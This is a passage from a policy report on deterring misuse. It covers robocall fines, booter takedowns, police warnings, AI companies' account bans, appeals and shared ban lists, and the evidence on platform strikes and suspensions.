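| FTC robocall cases, 2004 to early 2019 | $1.5 billion | $121 million | 8% |
| FTC's first ticket-bot cases, 2021 | $31 million | $3.7 million | 12% |

In 2018 the FCC fined Adrian Abramovich, a Florida telemarketer, $120 million for almost 97 million calls with falsified caller ID. At the FCC's average rate of collection, a fine that size would bring in about $3,900. That average may understate what is eventually collected, because some of the fines were recent and the Justice Department may have recovered more since. But a caller who knew the collection rate would have had little reason to care whether the next fine was $10 million or $100 million.

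A later case allows a comparison between fining callers and blocking their calls. A group made more than five billion calls about car warranties in three months, although two of its leaders were already under lifetime bans on telemarketing. In 2022 the FCC told phone companies to stop carrying the group's calls. Car warranty calls then fell by 99%, according to figures the FCC took from RoboKiller, a company that sells call-blocking software. In 2023 the FCC fined the group almost $300 million. The group may have moved on to other scams, so the drop in warranty calls probably overstates the drop in harm. But the drop came before the fine, and it did not depend on the callers having any money or changing their minds.

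The FCC has more power over companies that need its permission to operate. In January 2024 thousands of New Hampshire voters received a call in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice discouraged them from voting in a primary. Lingo Telecom, the phone company that carried the calls, agreed to pay $1 million and tighten its checks on customers. The FCC fined Steve Kramer, the political consultant who arranged the calls, $6 million. Kramer did not deny his role, but in June 2025 a New Hampshire jury acquitted him of voter suppression and impersonating a candidate because it was not convinced that his actions fitted those crimes.

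Software that buys tickets faster than any person can is another old form of automated misuse. In December 2016, Congress passed the Better Online Ticket Sales (BOTS) Act, which makes it illegal to bypass the controls a ticket site uses to enforce its purchase limits. Someone who told an AI agent to open ten accounts to get around a four-ticket limit could break the same law.

The FTC brought no cases under the Act for four years. In January 2021 it filed three, against New York ticket brokers that had allegedly bought more than 150,000 tickets. The penalties came to $31 million, but the brokers could not afford that and had to pay only $3.7 million. The FTC then sued a Maryland broker in August 2025, and Live Nation and its subsidiary Ticketmaster a month later. All five lawsuits in those almost nine years were against businesses, although some also named their owners. A person using a bot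 to buy a few extra tickets had practically nothing to fear from the Act. Nobody has measured whether the lawsuits changed how many people use bots, but with so few cases there is little reason to expect they did.

### What reduced paid denial-of-service attacks

Much better evidence comes from denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website or home internet connection with traffic until it stops working. Websites called booters sell these attacks to people with little technical skill, typically for $10 to $20 a month. Many customers are teenagers trying to knock opponents out of online games.

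In *Booting the Booters*, Collier, Thomas and colleagues measured how the number of attacks changed after police acted. They counted attacks without relying on police records or victims' reports. Many booters send small requests to badly configured computers around the world and forge the victim's address on them, so that the computers send much larger replies to the victim. The researchers used records from decoy computers that booters had unknowingly recruited, which logged the victim's address when they received a forged request. They also collected the running totals of attacks that booters publish to attract customers.

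They then modelled the number of attacks in each week from June 2016 to April 2019:

expected attacks in week t = exp(a + 0.010t + s + d).

Here a sets the starting level, 0.010t represents growth of about 1% a week, and s adjusts for the time of year, since attacks rise during school holidays. The term d is zero in ordinary weeks and negative while attacks are unusually low. In the weeks after the FBI seized 15 booter domains in December 2018, d was −0.393. Since exp(−0.393) is about 0.68, there were about 32% fewer attacks than expected.

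| Event | Change in attacks | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Sentencing over the vDOS booter, December 2017 | 24% fewer | 3 weeks |
| Sentencing over the Mirai attack software, and other police action, October 2018 | 40% fewer | 8 weeks |
| Takedown of Webstresser, then the largest booter, April 2018 | 21% fewer | 3 weeks |
| Closure of the booter section of HackForums, October 2016 | 30% fewer | 13 weeks |
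| FBI seizure of 15 domains and three arrests, December 2018 | 32% fewer | 10 weeks |
| British police adverts, December 2017 to June 2018 | Growth in attacks on the UK stopped | While the adverts ran, and about two months more |

The sentencing results provide no evidence that harsher sentences reduce attacks more. The operator of the booter Titaniumstresser received two years in custody in April 2017, and newspapers covered the case widely, but there was no significant drop in attacks in the model. The drops came after a suspended sentence in the vDOS case and home confinement in the Mirai case. Collier and colleagues conclude that publicity about court cases has no consistent effect on attacks.

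Closing many booters at once, or the forum where they advertised, had a longer effect than closing one. This effect was mostly incapacitation, because users could not find a working service. But the 13-week drop after HackForums closed its booter section may be partly due to a police operation against booter customers. Police in several countries arrested 34 people and cautioned 101 in December 2016, within those 13 weeks, and the data cannot separate the effect of the operation from that of the closure.

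The researchers found the unusual drops first and then matched them to events, which makes coincidental matches more likely than if they had chosen the events in advance. Their decoys also missed some types of attack. After March 2019 the booters' own totals grew while the decoys recorded little growth, probably because customers had moved to methods that the decoys don't detect. Enforcement can also provoke people. Attacks on the Netherlands more than doubled after Dutch police led the Webstresser operation.

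The adverts are the most relevant result for uninformed users. The National Crime Agency (NCA), which investigates serious crime in Britain, paid Google a few thousand pounds to warn people in the UK who searched for booters that the attacks were illegal. During 2017 the trend line for attacks had a slope of 3.2 for the UK and 5.3 for the United States. While the adverts ran, the American slope rose to 6.8 and the British one fell to −0.1.

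The United States is a reasonable comparison, because gamers in the two countries use many of the same forums and saw the same news. But the adverts started within days of the vDOS sentencing in Britain, and the Webstresser arrests followed in April. Those events could explain part of the British result, though neither affected the UK figures elsewhere for more than a few weeks. The study also had to assume that people mostly attack victims in their own country.

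Collier and colleagues doubt that the adverts worked by making users weigh the risk of punishment. Booter users widely believed that the attacks were harmless and more or less legal, and the adverts contradicted this just as new users were looking for a service. On that reading, the adverts worked by informing people that the attacks were illegal, without making anyone more likely to be caught.

### Later takedowns and adverts

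Other researchers have found weaker effects. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019), Kopp and colleagues' study of the FBI's December 2018 operation, found that a replacement domain for one seized booter was among the world's million most popular sites within three days. The booter's owner had registered the domain six months earlier and kept it in reserve.

Police tried again on a larger scale in December 2022, when they seized 49 domains and shut down about half of the booters then operating. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) found that attacks worldwide fell by 20–40%, but only for about six weeks. More than half of the seized sites came back, typically within a day, although the replacements drew 80–90% fewer visitors. In May 2023 police seized 13 more domains. All of those booters returned, typically within two days, and the number of attacks barely changed. The two largest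 booters survived both rounds, according to *Taking Down Booters*, a summary on the Cambridge security research blog Light Blue Touchpaper.

The NCA also set up fake booters that showed a warning to anyone who registered, to make customers wonder whether the next site they tried belonged to the police. Vu and colleagues found signs in online discussions that users felt less safe and that some operators had left the business. Judging by the attack figures, though, too few operators seem to have left to have a lasting effect.

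Police in other countries copied the British adverts. Moneva and Leukfeldt (2023), in *The effect of online ad campaigns on DDoS-attacks*, compared changes in attacks during seven campaigns in 2021 and 2022 with changes in places that had no campaign. The campaigns ran in Denmark, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway, Portugal and Sweden, according to ONE Conference's *The effect of online ad campaigns on cybercrime*. Vu and colleagues describe the results as mixed and short-term. The British campaign therefore looks like the best case, and a police force copying it should expect weaker results.

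### Police visits and letters

Adverts reach people before they offend. Once someone has offended, British police can visit them at home, send a "cease and desist" letter that warns of prosecution, or invite them to a workshop on legal uses of their skills. These warnings resemble a professional regulator's first letter, but the recipient has no professional licence to lose.

The largest set of results comes from the National Crime Agency's *Cyber Prevent* (2026), which followed 1,041 people whom police had referred to the agency's prevention programme since December 2017. Four-fifths of them were under 18. By September 2025, six (0.58%) had a proven new offence under the Computer Misuse Act, Britain's hacking law, and 144 (13.8%) had a proven new offence of any kind.

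The NCA says the hacking figure is about half its benchmark of 1.14%. The two numbers measure different things. The benchmark comes from a survey in which ordinary teenagers admitted to repeated cyber offending, whereas the programme counted only offences in police records, and few hackers are caught. Even if the numbers were comparable, the difference could be due to chance, because the NCA's 95% confidence interval runs from 0.3% to 1.3%, which includes the benchmark.

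For crime in general, the NCA compares its participants' reoffending with official rates of 25.8% for adults and 32.9% for children. But police may choose people for the programme partly because they seem unlikely to reoffend. The NCA acknowledges that it has no comparison group and does not claim that the programme caused the low rates.

Reoffending among participants with a fraud record is relevant to deliberate misuse. Of the 15 participants with an earlier offence of fraud by false representation, 40% committed another offence of some kind, compared with 13.4% of the other participants. Fifteen people are too few to prove much, but the NCA's staff already believed that offenders motivated by money need something different.

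For *An evaluation of police interventions for cybercrime prevention*, Bada, Hutchings and colleagues (2023) wrote to 182 people who had received a visit, letter or workshop from police, and 23 completed the survey. Of the 20 who described their behaviour since, 14 reported no harmful online activity, and nobody reported more than before. People who had attended a workshop did no better than those who had received only a visit or letter. Respondents' views on how likely they were to be caught, or how severe the punishment would be, did not seem to deter them.

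This is weak evidence because so few people replied. Anyone still attacking websites would have had good reason to ignore a letter about his offending. Some of those who replied might have stopped anyway, and one had stopped ten months before the police contacted him. Still, one respondent's explanation fits the advert results. He said that "finding out how illegal it is" had made him think about his future.

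Stronger evidence that a light response can work comes from offline crime. The College of Policing, which sets standards for police in England and Wales, summarises a review of 19 studies of low-risk offenders aged 12 to 17. If 50% of those who go through the formal justice system reoffend, about 44% of those whom police divert from it would. The reduction is modest, but diversion is also cheaper and spares teenagers a criminal record.

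### From booter customers to agent users

For young people who don't realise that what they are doing is a crime, early contact has better support than severe sentences. Neither the adverts nor the takedowns in the booter studies tested whether a higher chance of being caught deters people, and no police force has made arrests much more likely in one place, left them unchanged in another, and compared the results. General research on crime still gives good reason to think that a higher chance of being caught matters, but the booter studies add little to that evidence.

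Many people who misuse agents are probably like booter customers. They are curious or annoyed with someone, the tool does the difficult part, and they may not know that flooding an inbox or getting past a login can be illegal. An early warning is a sensible first response to them, but not to someone like the Seoul suspect, who had worked in computer security and allegedly tried to extort his victims. He would already have known that this was a crime.

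Takedowns carry over less well to AI agents. Booters sell only denial-of-service attacks, so police can seize their domains without inconveniencing lawful users. Most AI agents are general-purpose products with millions of lawful users, so police could seize only services built specifically for misuse. A person can also download a capable model and run an agent on their own computer, where there is no website to take down.

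Police also have to identify people before they can visit them. They got the addresses for some of the early visits from the leaked customer database of a booter called LizardStresser. An AI company's account records could also identify users, if the law lets police see them and the user gave real details. Someone running a downloaded model leaves no such records with a company.

Researchers would also need a way to count misuse that doesn't depend on who gets caught. For hacking, they could set up decoy websites and record how often agents attack them, much as the booter researchers did. Harassment is harder to count because the messages go to real people. The best substitute may be a regular survey that asks a random sample of the public about automated messages. With either measure, police could show warnings in randomly chosen regions and see whether misuse fell there. To find out which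 warnings stop people from repeating the misuse, they could run the kind of randomised trial that Bada and colleagues recommended for the British programme, with workshops for one group and letters and visits for the other.

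## Account bans by AI companies

An AI company can close a user's account without knowing who the user is, whereas police need a suspect and a court needs a named party. If an agent runs on the company's model, closing the account also stops the agent, even halfway through a task. A ban is therefore the fastest penalty against most unregulated users. But it can be easy to escape, because the person may open another account or move to another model.

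### From detection to police referral

In *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, describes its process for dealing with violent users. Software first scans conversations and account behaviour for signs of misuse. Some of it checks for known illegal material, and some uses AI models to judge what a conversation means. Anthropic, which makes Claude, uses specially prompted or trained versions of Claude to detect violations. Several can run at once during a conversation, each looking for a different kind of harm, according to Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026).

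This software can check what a user asks for, but often not what the user does with the result. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a "gray zone" of requests, such as translating a text or creating a website, that could be innocent or part of a crime. The agent that sent 60 emails to a landlord's employer would be hard to catch if each email was polite. But a long task gives the software more to check than a single question does, because the model has to process every step.

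Trained staff then review the accounts that the software flags. They read the surrounding conversation and check for patterns over time, so they have a better chance of telling a crime novelist from someone planning a crime. But they still have to rely on what the user chose to tell the chatbot.

If OpenAI finds a violation, it can send a warning, limit what the account can do, or close it. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* lists the violation's severity and any earlier violations among the factors it considers. In an earlier EU filing, OpenAI gave repeated uploads of forbidden material as a reason to close an account. Someone with earlier violations who opens a new account looks like a first offender unless the company connects the two accounts.

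When OpenAI decides to ban a user, it tries to cut off access immediately. It may also close the user's other accounts and try to block new ones. The user can appeal, but OpenAI also decides the appeal.

OpenAI notifies police when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. Most bans, including those for violence, are known only to the company and the user. A harasser who loses an account may therefore face no other consequence. The same is true of a lawyer, because neither company's published process includes telling a professional regulator.

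### Programming interfaces and downloaded models

Many agents reach the model through an API, which lets one company's software send requests to another company's model, rather than through a chat website. Suppose a start-up sells a debt-collection agent built on Claude. Anthropic can see the start-up's account and the requests it sends, but may not know which of the start-up's 5,000 customers is using the agent to threaten people. Anthropic can warn the start-up or ban it, but a ban would cut off all 5,000 customers. Only the start-up can ban the one responsible, and it may have nobody reviewing how customers use the agent and may not want to lose a paying customer.

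The company can act more directly when the API customer is the offender. OpenAI banned a group of ChatGPT accounts and one API customer over a romance scam that was very likely based in Cambodia (*Disrupting malicious uses of our models*, 2026). The scam combined human workers with an automated chatbot that posed as a flirtatious receptionist. Judging by their ChatGPT prompts, the scammers may have been dealing with hundreds of targets at a time.

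An account ban cannot stop someone from using a model that runs on their own computers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a user, probably an independent consultant, who used Claude to build a phone surveillance system for Mali's state intelligence service. The system covered about 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic closed the account, which ended Claude's help with the engineering. But the finished system used locally installed models, so the ban did not stop the agency from running it.

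### What the ban figures count

Anthropic publishes the number of accounts it bans in each half-year. It reported 1.1 million banned accounts for the second half of 2024 (Anthropic, 2025) and 11.4 million for the first half of 2026 (Anthropic, 2026).

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
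| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

These figures measure how much enforcement Anthropic does, not whether bans deter anyone. Like the counts of fake citations, the total depends on how many people use the tool and how often someone notices misuse. It also rises when banned users return and are banned again. If Anthropic closed 1,000 accounts and every owner came back once and lost a second account, it would count 2,000 bans, compared with 1,000 if they had all stayed away.

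The total includes bans for reasons other than harmful use. In August 2025 Anthropic described bans as a response to violations of its Usage Policy, which sets out what people may not do with Claude. By January 2026 it also listed violations of its terms of service and of its rules on which countries it serves (Anthropic, 2026). A student banned for doing homework from an unsupported country would count the same as a scammer. Anthropic does not break the total down by reason, so location rules or people who open accounts in bulk could account for much of the nearly eightfold rise in 2026.

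Software probably makes most of these decisions. Banning 11.4 million accounts in six months means about 63,000 a day, and reviewing each one for five minutes would occupy about 1,000 people full time.

A smaller group of serious cases would be more useful for studying repeat misuse. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) covers 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic could follow the owners of accounts like these for a year and publish the share it catches again. This repeat rate would leave out anyone who came back undetected or moved to another company.

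OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page for the first half of 2026 gives totals for child safety reports and government requests for user data, but not for banned accounts or appeals. Governments made 620 requests for data other than the content of conversations, 146 requests for content and 28 emergency requests. These numbers are small for a service with hundreds of millions of users, which suggests that police rarely use account records to identify people who misuse AI.

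OpenAI's figures for the European Union do not show how many accounts it has banned. Its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that the company counts warnings as suspensions and may record several actions over a single item, for instance if it removes the item and closes the account. Google's security researchers have described individual cases of people misusing its Gemini models, but the company does not seem to publish a total for banned Gemini accounts.

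### Coming back and switching models

The best evidence on what people do after a ban comes from the companies' investigations of organised groups. OpenAI exposed more than 40 such networks between February 2024 and October 2025. One, a Russian propaganda operation that OpenAI calls "Stop News", returned after the company exposed it in October 2024. Its operators then made fewer images and more text, and had ChatGPT write prompts apparently meant for another company's video tool. OpenAI says scammers also very often try to restart after a ban, changing some of their behaviour to avoid detection.

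In Bangladesh, one person rotated among 29 Claude accounts while producing fake political news. Anthropic's count of bans would count him 29 times. Anthropic expected him to try again and set up software to recognise his methods. He had also written a program to schedule YouTube videos a month ahead, so a ban would not have stopped any already scheduled.

Some users work with several companies' models. In 2025, Anthropic exposed an influence operation that OpenAI linked to people whose ChatGPT accounts it had closed in 2024. They may have moved to Claude because of the ban, or may have been using both all along.

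Like a ban, a refusal by the model can leave a user free to continue by other means. In October 2025, ChatGPT declined to help a user linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a smear campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi. About two weeks later, the user asked ChatGPT to polish a progress report on the campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. The user's other reports mentioned Chinese models running on the operation's own computers. Kirk explains in *Inside the underground market for AI access* (2026) that some people also use resold access or stolen credentials, which makes misuse harder to trace.

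These cases probably exaggerate how often ordinary users come back. Anthropic says it chose the most notable cases, and many of the people involved were working for a government or a criminal group. Someone who used an agent to pester a former partner may give up after losing one account, and no company would report it. But companies also miss people who return undetected, so the true repeat rate could be higher or lower than these reports suggest.

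The deterrence model helps explain why a ban has so little effect on some people. The user's loss, S, is the difference in value between the account and the next best option. If setting up a similar account with a competitor takes two hours and the user values that time at $20 an hour, S is $40, compared with $300,000 for the licensed professional in the earlier example. Any misuse that brings in more than $40 is then profitable even if detection is certain. A programmer with years of projects in one account would lose much more than $40, so the threat of a ban deters established customers more than people with throwaway accounts.

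Bans can still reduce harm by incapacitation. Suppose an agent sends scam messages at a steady rate, the company takes D days to detect each new account, and the scammer needs R days to start again after each ban. Compared with leaving the scammer alone, bans prevent this share of the messages:

R / (D + R).

If detection takes ten days and a scammer returns one day after being banned, bans prevent only 9% of the scammer's messages. Cutting detection time to one day would raise that to 50%. Keeping detection at ten days but making the scammer take ten days to return, perhaps through identity checks, would have the same effect.

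### The second account at Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026 a teenager killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned her from ChatGPT in June 2025. Two weeks after the attack, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president for global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that software had flagged the account and staff had considered whether to tell the police. They found no "credible and imminent planning" of violence, so they closed the account and did not tell the police. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police confirmed that OpenAI contacted them after the attack (*RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT*, 2026).

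News stories such as CP24's *Tumbler Ridge shooter had second ChatGPT account after ban* (2026) then reported that the attacker had got around the ban with a second account. O'Leary's letter confirms most of this. OpenAI already had a system for detecting banned users who return, but found the second account only after the attacker's name became public. It then gave the account to the police.

O'Leary presented the second account as a failure to catch a returning user, but did not say when the attacker opened it, so the attacker may have had it before the ban. O'Leary also did not say what the attacker used it for. The letter is therefore good evidence that the ban failed to keep the attacker off ChatGPT, but it is no evidence that the second account contributed to the attack.

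OpenAI had been revising its rules on police referrals for several months before the letter. Reviewers can now refer a user to police even if the user has not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. Mental health and behavioural experts help them with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would report the June 2025 account if it discovered the account today. Because new criteria don't affect an old case unless someone reopens it, a company that changes its criteria for reporting violence should also recheck its recent bans.

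O'Leary also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, regular reviews of how sensitive the detection software should be, and better detection of returning users, with priority for the most dangerous. The last promise matters most for repeated misuse, but OpenAI has not published figures showing whether it now catches more returning users.

The attack has also led to lawsuits. British Columbia sued OpenAI in September 2026 for failing to alert the authorities (Moon, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*, 2026). In a separate set of claims against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, 30 more plaintiffs joined, bringing the total to 37 plaintiffs (Global News, *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*). These lawsuits give AI companies a strong reason to report more users to the police.

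Reporting more users will mean reporting more harmless ones. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 million people use a chatbot and 1,000 of them are planning serious violence. Software that flags 90% of the dangerous users and only 0.1% of everyone else will flag 900 dangerous people and about 100,000 harmless ones. Even if reviewers clear 99% of the harmless users, police will receive reports on about 1,000 harmless people and at most 900 dangerous ones. A visit from armed officers could frighten or endanger someone who was writing a thriller.

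### Wrongful bans and weak appeals

Anthropic overturned 42,000 bans in the first half of 2026, but the number of wrongful bans could be much higher, because users appealed only about 3.5% of all bans. If the unappealed bans were wrong as often as the appealed ones, about 1.2 million bans would have been wrong in total. The real number is probably well below that, since people who know they broke the rules have less reason to appeal, and people who open accounts in bulk may not care about losing one.

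The success rate of appeals against Anthropic's account bans rose from 3% to 11% within six months. Anthropic may have made more mistakes as it banned more accounts, or it may have become more willing to reverse its decisions. Outsiders cannot tell which, because the company decides the appeals itself and does not publish its reasons.

Appeals succeed more often elsewhere. Under the Digital Services Act (DSA), an EU law on online services, users can challenge a platform's decision to remove their content or suspend their account. The European Commission says platforms have reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed through the platforms' own systems. Most of these decisions probably concerned social media posts, so the comparison does not show that Anthropic is more accurate. An AI company's appeals could have a low success rate because it makes few mistakes or because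 it rejects good appeals.

An independent reviewer could settle that, but needs to see the evidence. The DSA lets users take some disputes to outside bodies such as the Appeals Centre, which mostly deals with social media companies. According to its *Transparency Report* (2026), platforms cannot or will not hand over the content it needs in the vast majority of cases about suspended accounts. AI conversations would be even harder to share, since they may contain medical questions, legal problems or an employer's documents. A company could ask the user for permission to show the reviewer only the messages that led to the ban. Anthropic says that the DSA covers only some features of Claude's website and app, so some people it bans may not be able to take their case to an outside body.

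People who face a restraint order or the loss of a licence get much better protection than banned users do, including reasons for the decision. OpenAI says only that it "may" give a banned user details and reasons. A user who isn't told why he was banned cannot easily get a mistaken ban corrected, and if he did break a rule, he learns little about how to avoid breaking it again.

A company has a strong case for suspending an account before a hearing when the user's agent is causing harm. In the earlier furniture scam example, waiting a week for a hearing could cost many sellers money. The company can solve most of this problem by suspending the account at once, telling the user why, and having a person decide within a few days whether to make the ban permanent. A warning may be enough for a careless user who has harmed nobody. A freelancer who relies on an agent for paid work could lose a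 client during even a short suspension, so the company should handle appeals from people in that position first.

### Sharing information about banned users

AI companies already exchange information about serious misuse. A tip from OpenAI about people who had returned to its platform led Anthropic to a Kenyan operation that used Claude to write political tweets in batches of 50. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes how the company began investigating a Cambodian scam network after a lead from WhatsApp and later passed further information to other companies and the authorities. Anthropic shares technical details such as web addresses and the names of fake social media accounts.

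This sharing concerns particular investigations. Neither company describes a common list of everyone it has banned, so an ordinary harasser who loses a ChatGPT account can probably sign up for Claude the same day. A common list would make switching harder and give anyone who wants to keep using the leading models more to lose from misuse, but it would not affect the misuse of downloaded models.

A shared list would also make every wrongful ban more serious. At present, someone banned by mistake from one company's service can use a competitor's while appealing. A shared list could shut that person out of every major AI service, including those their employer or university expects them to use. A leaked entry such as "banned for violence" could also damage someone's life.

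Scrambling the email addresses on the list would give only limited protection. Each company would have to scramble addresses in the same way to find matches, so any company that already knew a person's address could check whether it was on the list. A banned person could also avoid a match by using a new address. To catch people who did this, companies would have to share phone numbers, payment details or identity documents, which would increase the harm from a leak.

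British banks and other businesses have run a similar system for decades through Cifas, a fraud prevention organisation. Members share records of people they believe have committed fraud, and need evidence strong enough to support a report to the police. A record can last six years and make it hard to open a bank account. People can ask to see their record, dispute it, and complain to an independent ombudsman. A list of banned AI users would need at least these safeguards. It should also cover only serious and deliberate misuse that a person has reviewed, which would exclude almost all of Anthropic's 11.4 million bans.

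Companies could measure switching without creating such a list. A cryptographic method called private set intersection lets two companies count the entries their lists share without showing each other the rest. OpenAI and Anthropic could use it to count how many people banned from one service for fraud opened an account with the other within 90 days. The count would miss anyone who used different details, so it would be a minimum figure for how many banned users switch.

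## Warnings, strikes and suspensions on online platforms

Social media and gaming companies have been warning and suspending ordinary people for years, and a few have measured what those people did next. AI companies have published little comparable evidence. Posting a threat differs from using an AI agent to target someone, but in both cases a company can restrict the person's account, and usually no professional regulator is involved.

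### How a strike system works

A strike is a recorded violation that brings the user closer to a heavier penalty. YouTube starts with a warning and blocks uploads for a week if the user breaks the rules again. Streaming Media's *YouTube Revises its Strikes System for Consistency and Clarity* describes the later steps, as YouTube announced them in 2019.

| Step | What happens |
|---|---|
| Warning | YouTube removes the content; the warning expires 90 days after the user completes an optional training session |
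| First strike | No uploads or live streams for one week |
| Second strike within 90 days | No new content for two weeks |
| Third strike, if the earlier ones have not expired | YouTube removes the channel |

YouTube can skip these steps and close an account after a single case of severe abuse.

Each strike gives the user more to lose from the next one. Someone with a clean record risks only a warning, while someone with two strikes could lose a channel that took years to build. Strikes expire, which gives users a reason to follow the rules until their record is clear. But a patient user could break the rules every four months and never lose the channel.

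In 2023 Facebook began waiting until about the seventh violation before restricting most accounts. Bickert (2023), a vice-president at its parent company Meta, explained in *How We're Improving Facebook's Penalty System* that the company used to resort quickly to long penalties, such as a 30-day block on posting. These penalties frustrated people who had made honest mistakes, taught them little, and sometimes let bad actors stay on the site longer, presumably because people who cannot post do not collect more strikes. Meta still acts immediately on the most serious violations, and according to its *Counting strikes*, one post can be enough to lose an account.

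### Why most first offenders stop

Strikes look very effective in the companies' own figures. YouTube's *Making our strikes system clear and consistent* reported in 2019 that 94% of people who receive a first strike never get a second. YouTube's *An update to Community Guidelines warnings* reported in 2023 that more than 80% of creators who receive a warning never break the rules again. Bickert wrote that nearly 80% of Facebook users with few strikes do not break the rules again in the next 60 days.

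These figures have no control group, so they do not show how many people would have stopped without a penalty. For example, someone who loses his temper online about once every five years has only about a 3% chance of doing it again within 60 days of an outburst, whether the company warns him, blocks him for a month or does nothing. The figures also improve when people leave the site or when the company misses their next violation.

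Many offenders also seem not to have known the rule. In *Procedural Justice and Self Governance on Twitter*, Katsaros, Tyler and colleagues (2022) surveyed 10,487 people who had recently broken Twitter's rules on hateful conduct, abuse or the promotion of self-harm. Nearly a third said they had posted the tweet because they thought it was appropriate, about a tenth said they had lost their temper, and only 1.6% said they had wanted to harm someone. The last figure is probably too low, because few people admit to malice and only 5.6% of those who saw the invitation started the survey. Twitter's records showed that 22% of respondents broke a rule again within 90 days.

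Meta now lets people erase a first strike by completing a short lesson, at most once in 12 months. According to Meta's *Creating Opportunities to Remove Strikes through Policy Education* (2025), about 7.1 million Facebook users opened an eligible violation notice over three months, and 2.1 million finished the lesson. Among those who answered a survey question about what had happened, nearly half said they had not known the rule, and over 35% said Meta had misunderstood their post.

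Meta's *Expanding our focus on better explaining our policies* reports that people who erased a strike by finishing a lesson became less likely to break the same rule again. But only about 30% of those who opened the notice in 2025 finished the lesson, and people who volunteer for a lesson probably already want to follow the rules. Meta could measure the lesson's effect by offering it to a random half of first offenders.

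### Facebook's deletion threshold

Researchers can sometimes make a fair comparison without withholding penalties at random. Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2022) did this in *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*, using 412 million Facebook comments that 1.3 million American adults posted between June and August 2022.

Facebook's software gave each comment a score for how likely it was to break the rules on violence and incitement. If the score passed one threshold, the software hid the comment from anyone who had not chosen to see all comments. If it passed a higher threshold, the software deleted the comment and warned its writer. Comments that score just below the deletion threshold are almost identical to those just above it, so their writers should be about equally likely to offend again. If the two groups of writers later behave sharply differently,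 the deletion and warning are the likely cause. Economists call this comparison a regression discontinuity design.

The threshold did not settle every case, because users could report a lower-scoring comment and other systems could spare a higher-scoring one. The researchers allowed for this with a ratio:

effect of deletion = jump in later violations at the threshold / jump in the chance of deletion at the threshold.

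Suppose, with invented numbers, that people just above the threshold are 50 percentage points more likely to have their comment deleted than people just below it, and commit 0.06 fewer violations on average. The estimated effect of deletion is then −0.06 / 0.5 = −0.12, or 0.12 fewer violations per person.

The table gives the real estimates. A "violation" is a later comment that Facebook hid or deleted, and each figure is a total since the original deletion. An asterisk marks a result that chance could easily explain.

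| Days since deletion | First offenders: violations | First offenders: posts and comments | Repeat offenders: violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | −0.117 | −4.6 | −0.107 |
| 14 | −0.144 | −5.7 | −0.155 |
| 21 | −0.196 | −4.0* | −0.166* |
| 28 | −0.192 | −2.0* | −0.277 |

First offenders just below the threshold averaged 0.23 violations in the following week, so deletion and a warning cut violations by about half. Part of this drop came from posting less, since warned users also wrote about a third fewer comments. After four weeks, the reduction in violations remained, but there was no clear reduction in posting. Most of the reduction in violations had built up in the first week, so the warning seems to have worked mainly early on, without a later rebound.

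Repeat offenders responded about as much as first offenders. But Facebook also suspended repeat offenders for a day, so the study cannot separate the effect of the suspension from that of the deletion and warning. The study covers only borderline comments. People who post blatant threats, which score far above the threshold, may react differently.

*Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (2026) reported two randomised trials with 200,000 users of Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours. Hiding a comment had no measurable effect on its writer's later behaviour. Hiding can still protect readers, but writers have little reason to change if they do not know their comments were hidden. An AI company that quietly slows down a suspicious agent should expect the same lack of effect on the agent's user.

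In threads with 20 or fewer comments, deleting a comment also reduced violations by other people. These people saw no sign that Facebook had deleted anything, so fear of punishment cannot explain the change. The more likely reason is that the deleted comment was no longer there to provoke them.

### Random warnings and suspensions

A randomised experiment gives a more direct comparison, because chance decides who is warned. In *Short of Suspension*, Yildirim, Nagler and colleagues (2021) tested whether warnings alone could reduce hateful language on Twitter. They identified accounts that Twitter seemed likely to suspend and saved lists of their followers. After Twitter suspended some of those accounts, the researchers selected 4,327 followers who had used hateful terms in at least 3% of their tweets. They randomly assigned each to receive one of six public warnings or none. The warnings told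 them that Twitter had suspended someone they followed and that they could be suspended too.

In the following week, the warnings reduced the share of hateful tweets by 0.7 percentage points from an average of about 7%, a relative fall of 10%. The group averaged eight tweets a day, so this meant roughly two fewer hateful tweets that week for every five people warned. The researchers found no effect after a month.

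Messages that stressed what users would lose with their account seemed to work least well, although the differences between messages were small. The researchers suggest that the warnings may have made people think about their language rather than fear suspension. The warnings came from strangers with about 100 followers, so an official warning might have a stronger effect, or it might provoke a backlash.

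The largest experiments on punishment come from the gaming platform Roblox. *In Suspense About Suspensions?* (Gleason, Leavitt and Daly, 2025) reports experiments that randomly varied the length of suspensions for users aged 13 or over, excluding extremely serious violations. They compared one hour with one day after a user's first violation in a month, and one day with three days after a second. All three researchers listed Roblox as an affiliation.

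| | First violation in a month | Second violation in a month |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 511,304 | 262,745 |
| Suspensions compared | 1 hour and 1 day | 1 day and 3 days |
| Reoffended after the shorter suspension | 27% | 47% |
| Relative reduction with the longer suspension | 6.7% | 8.1% |
| Relative reduction 21 days after it began | 3.1% | 4.6% |

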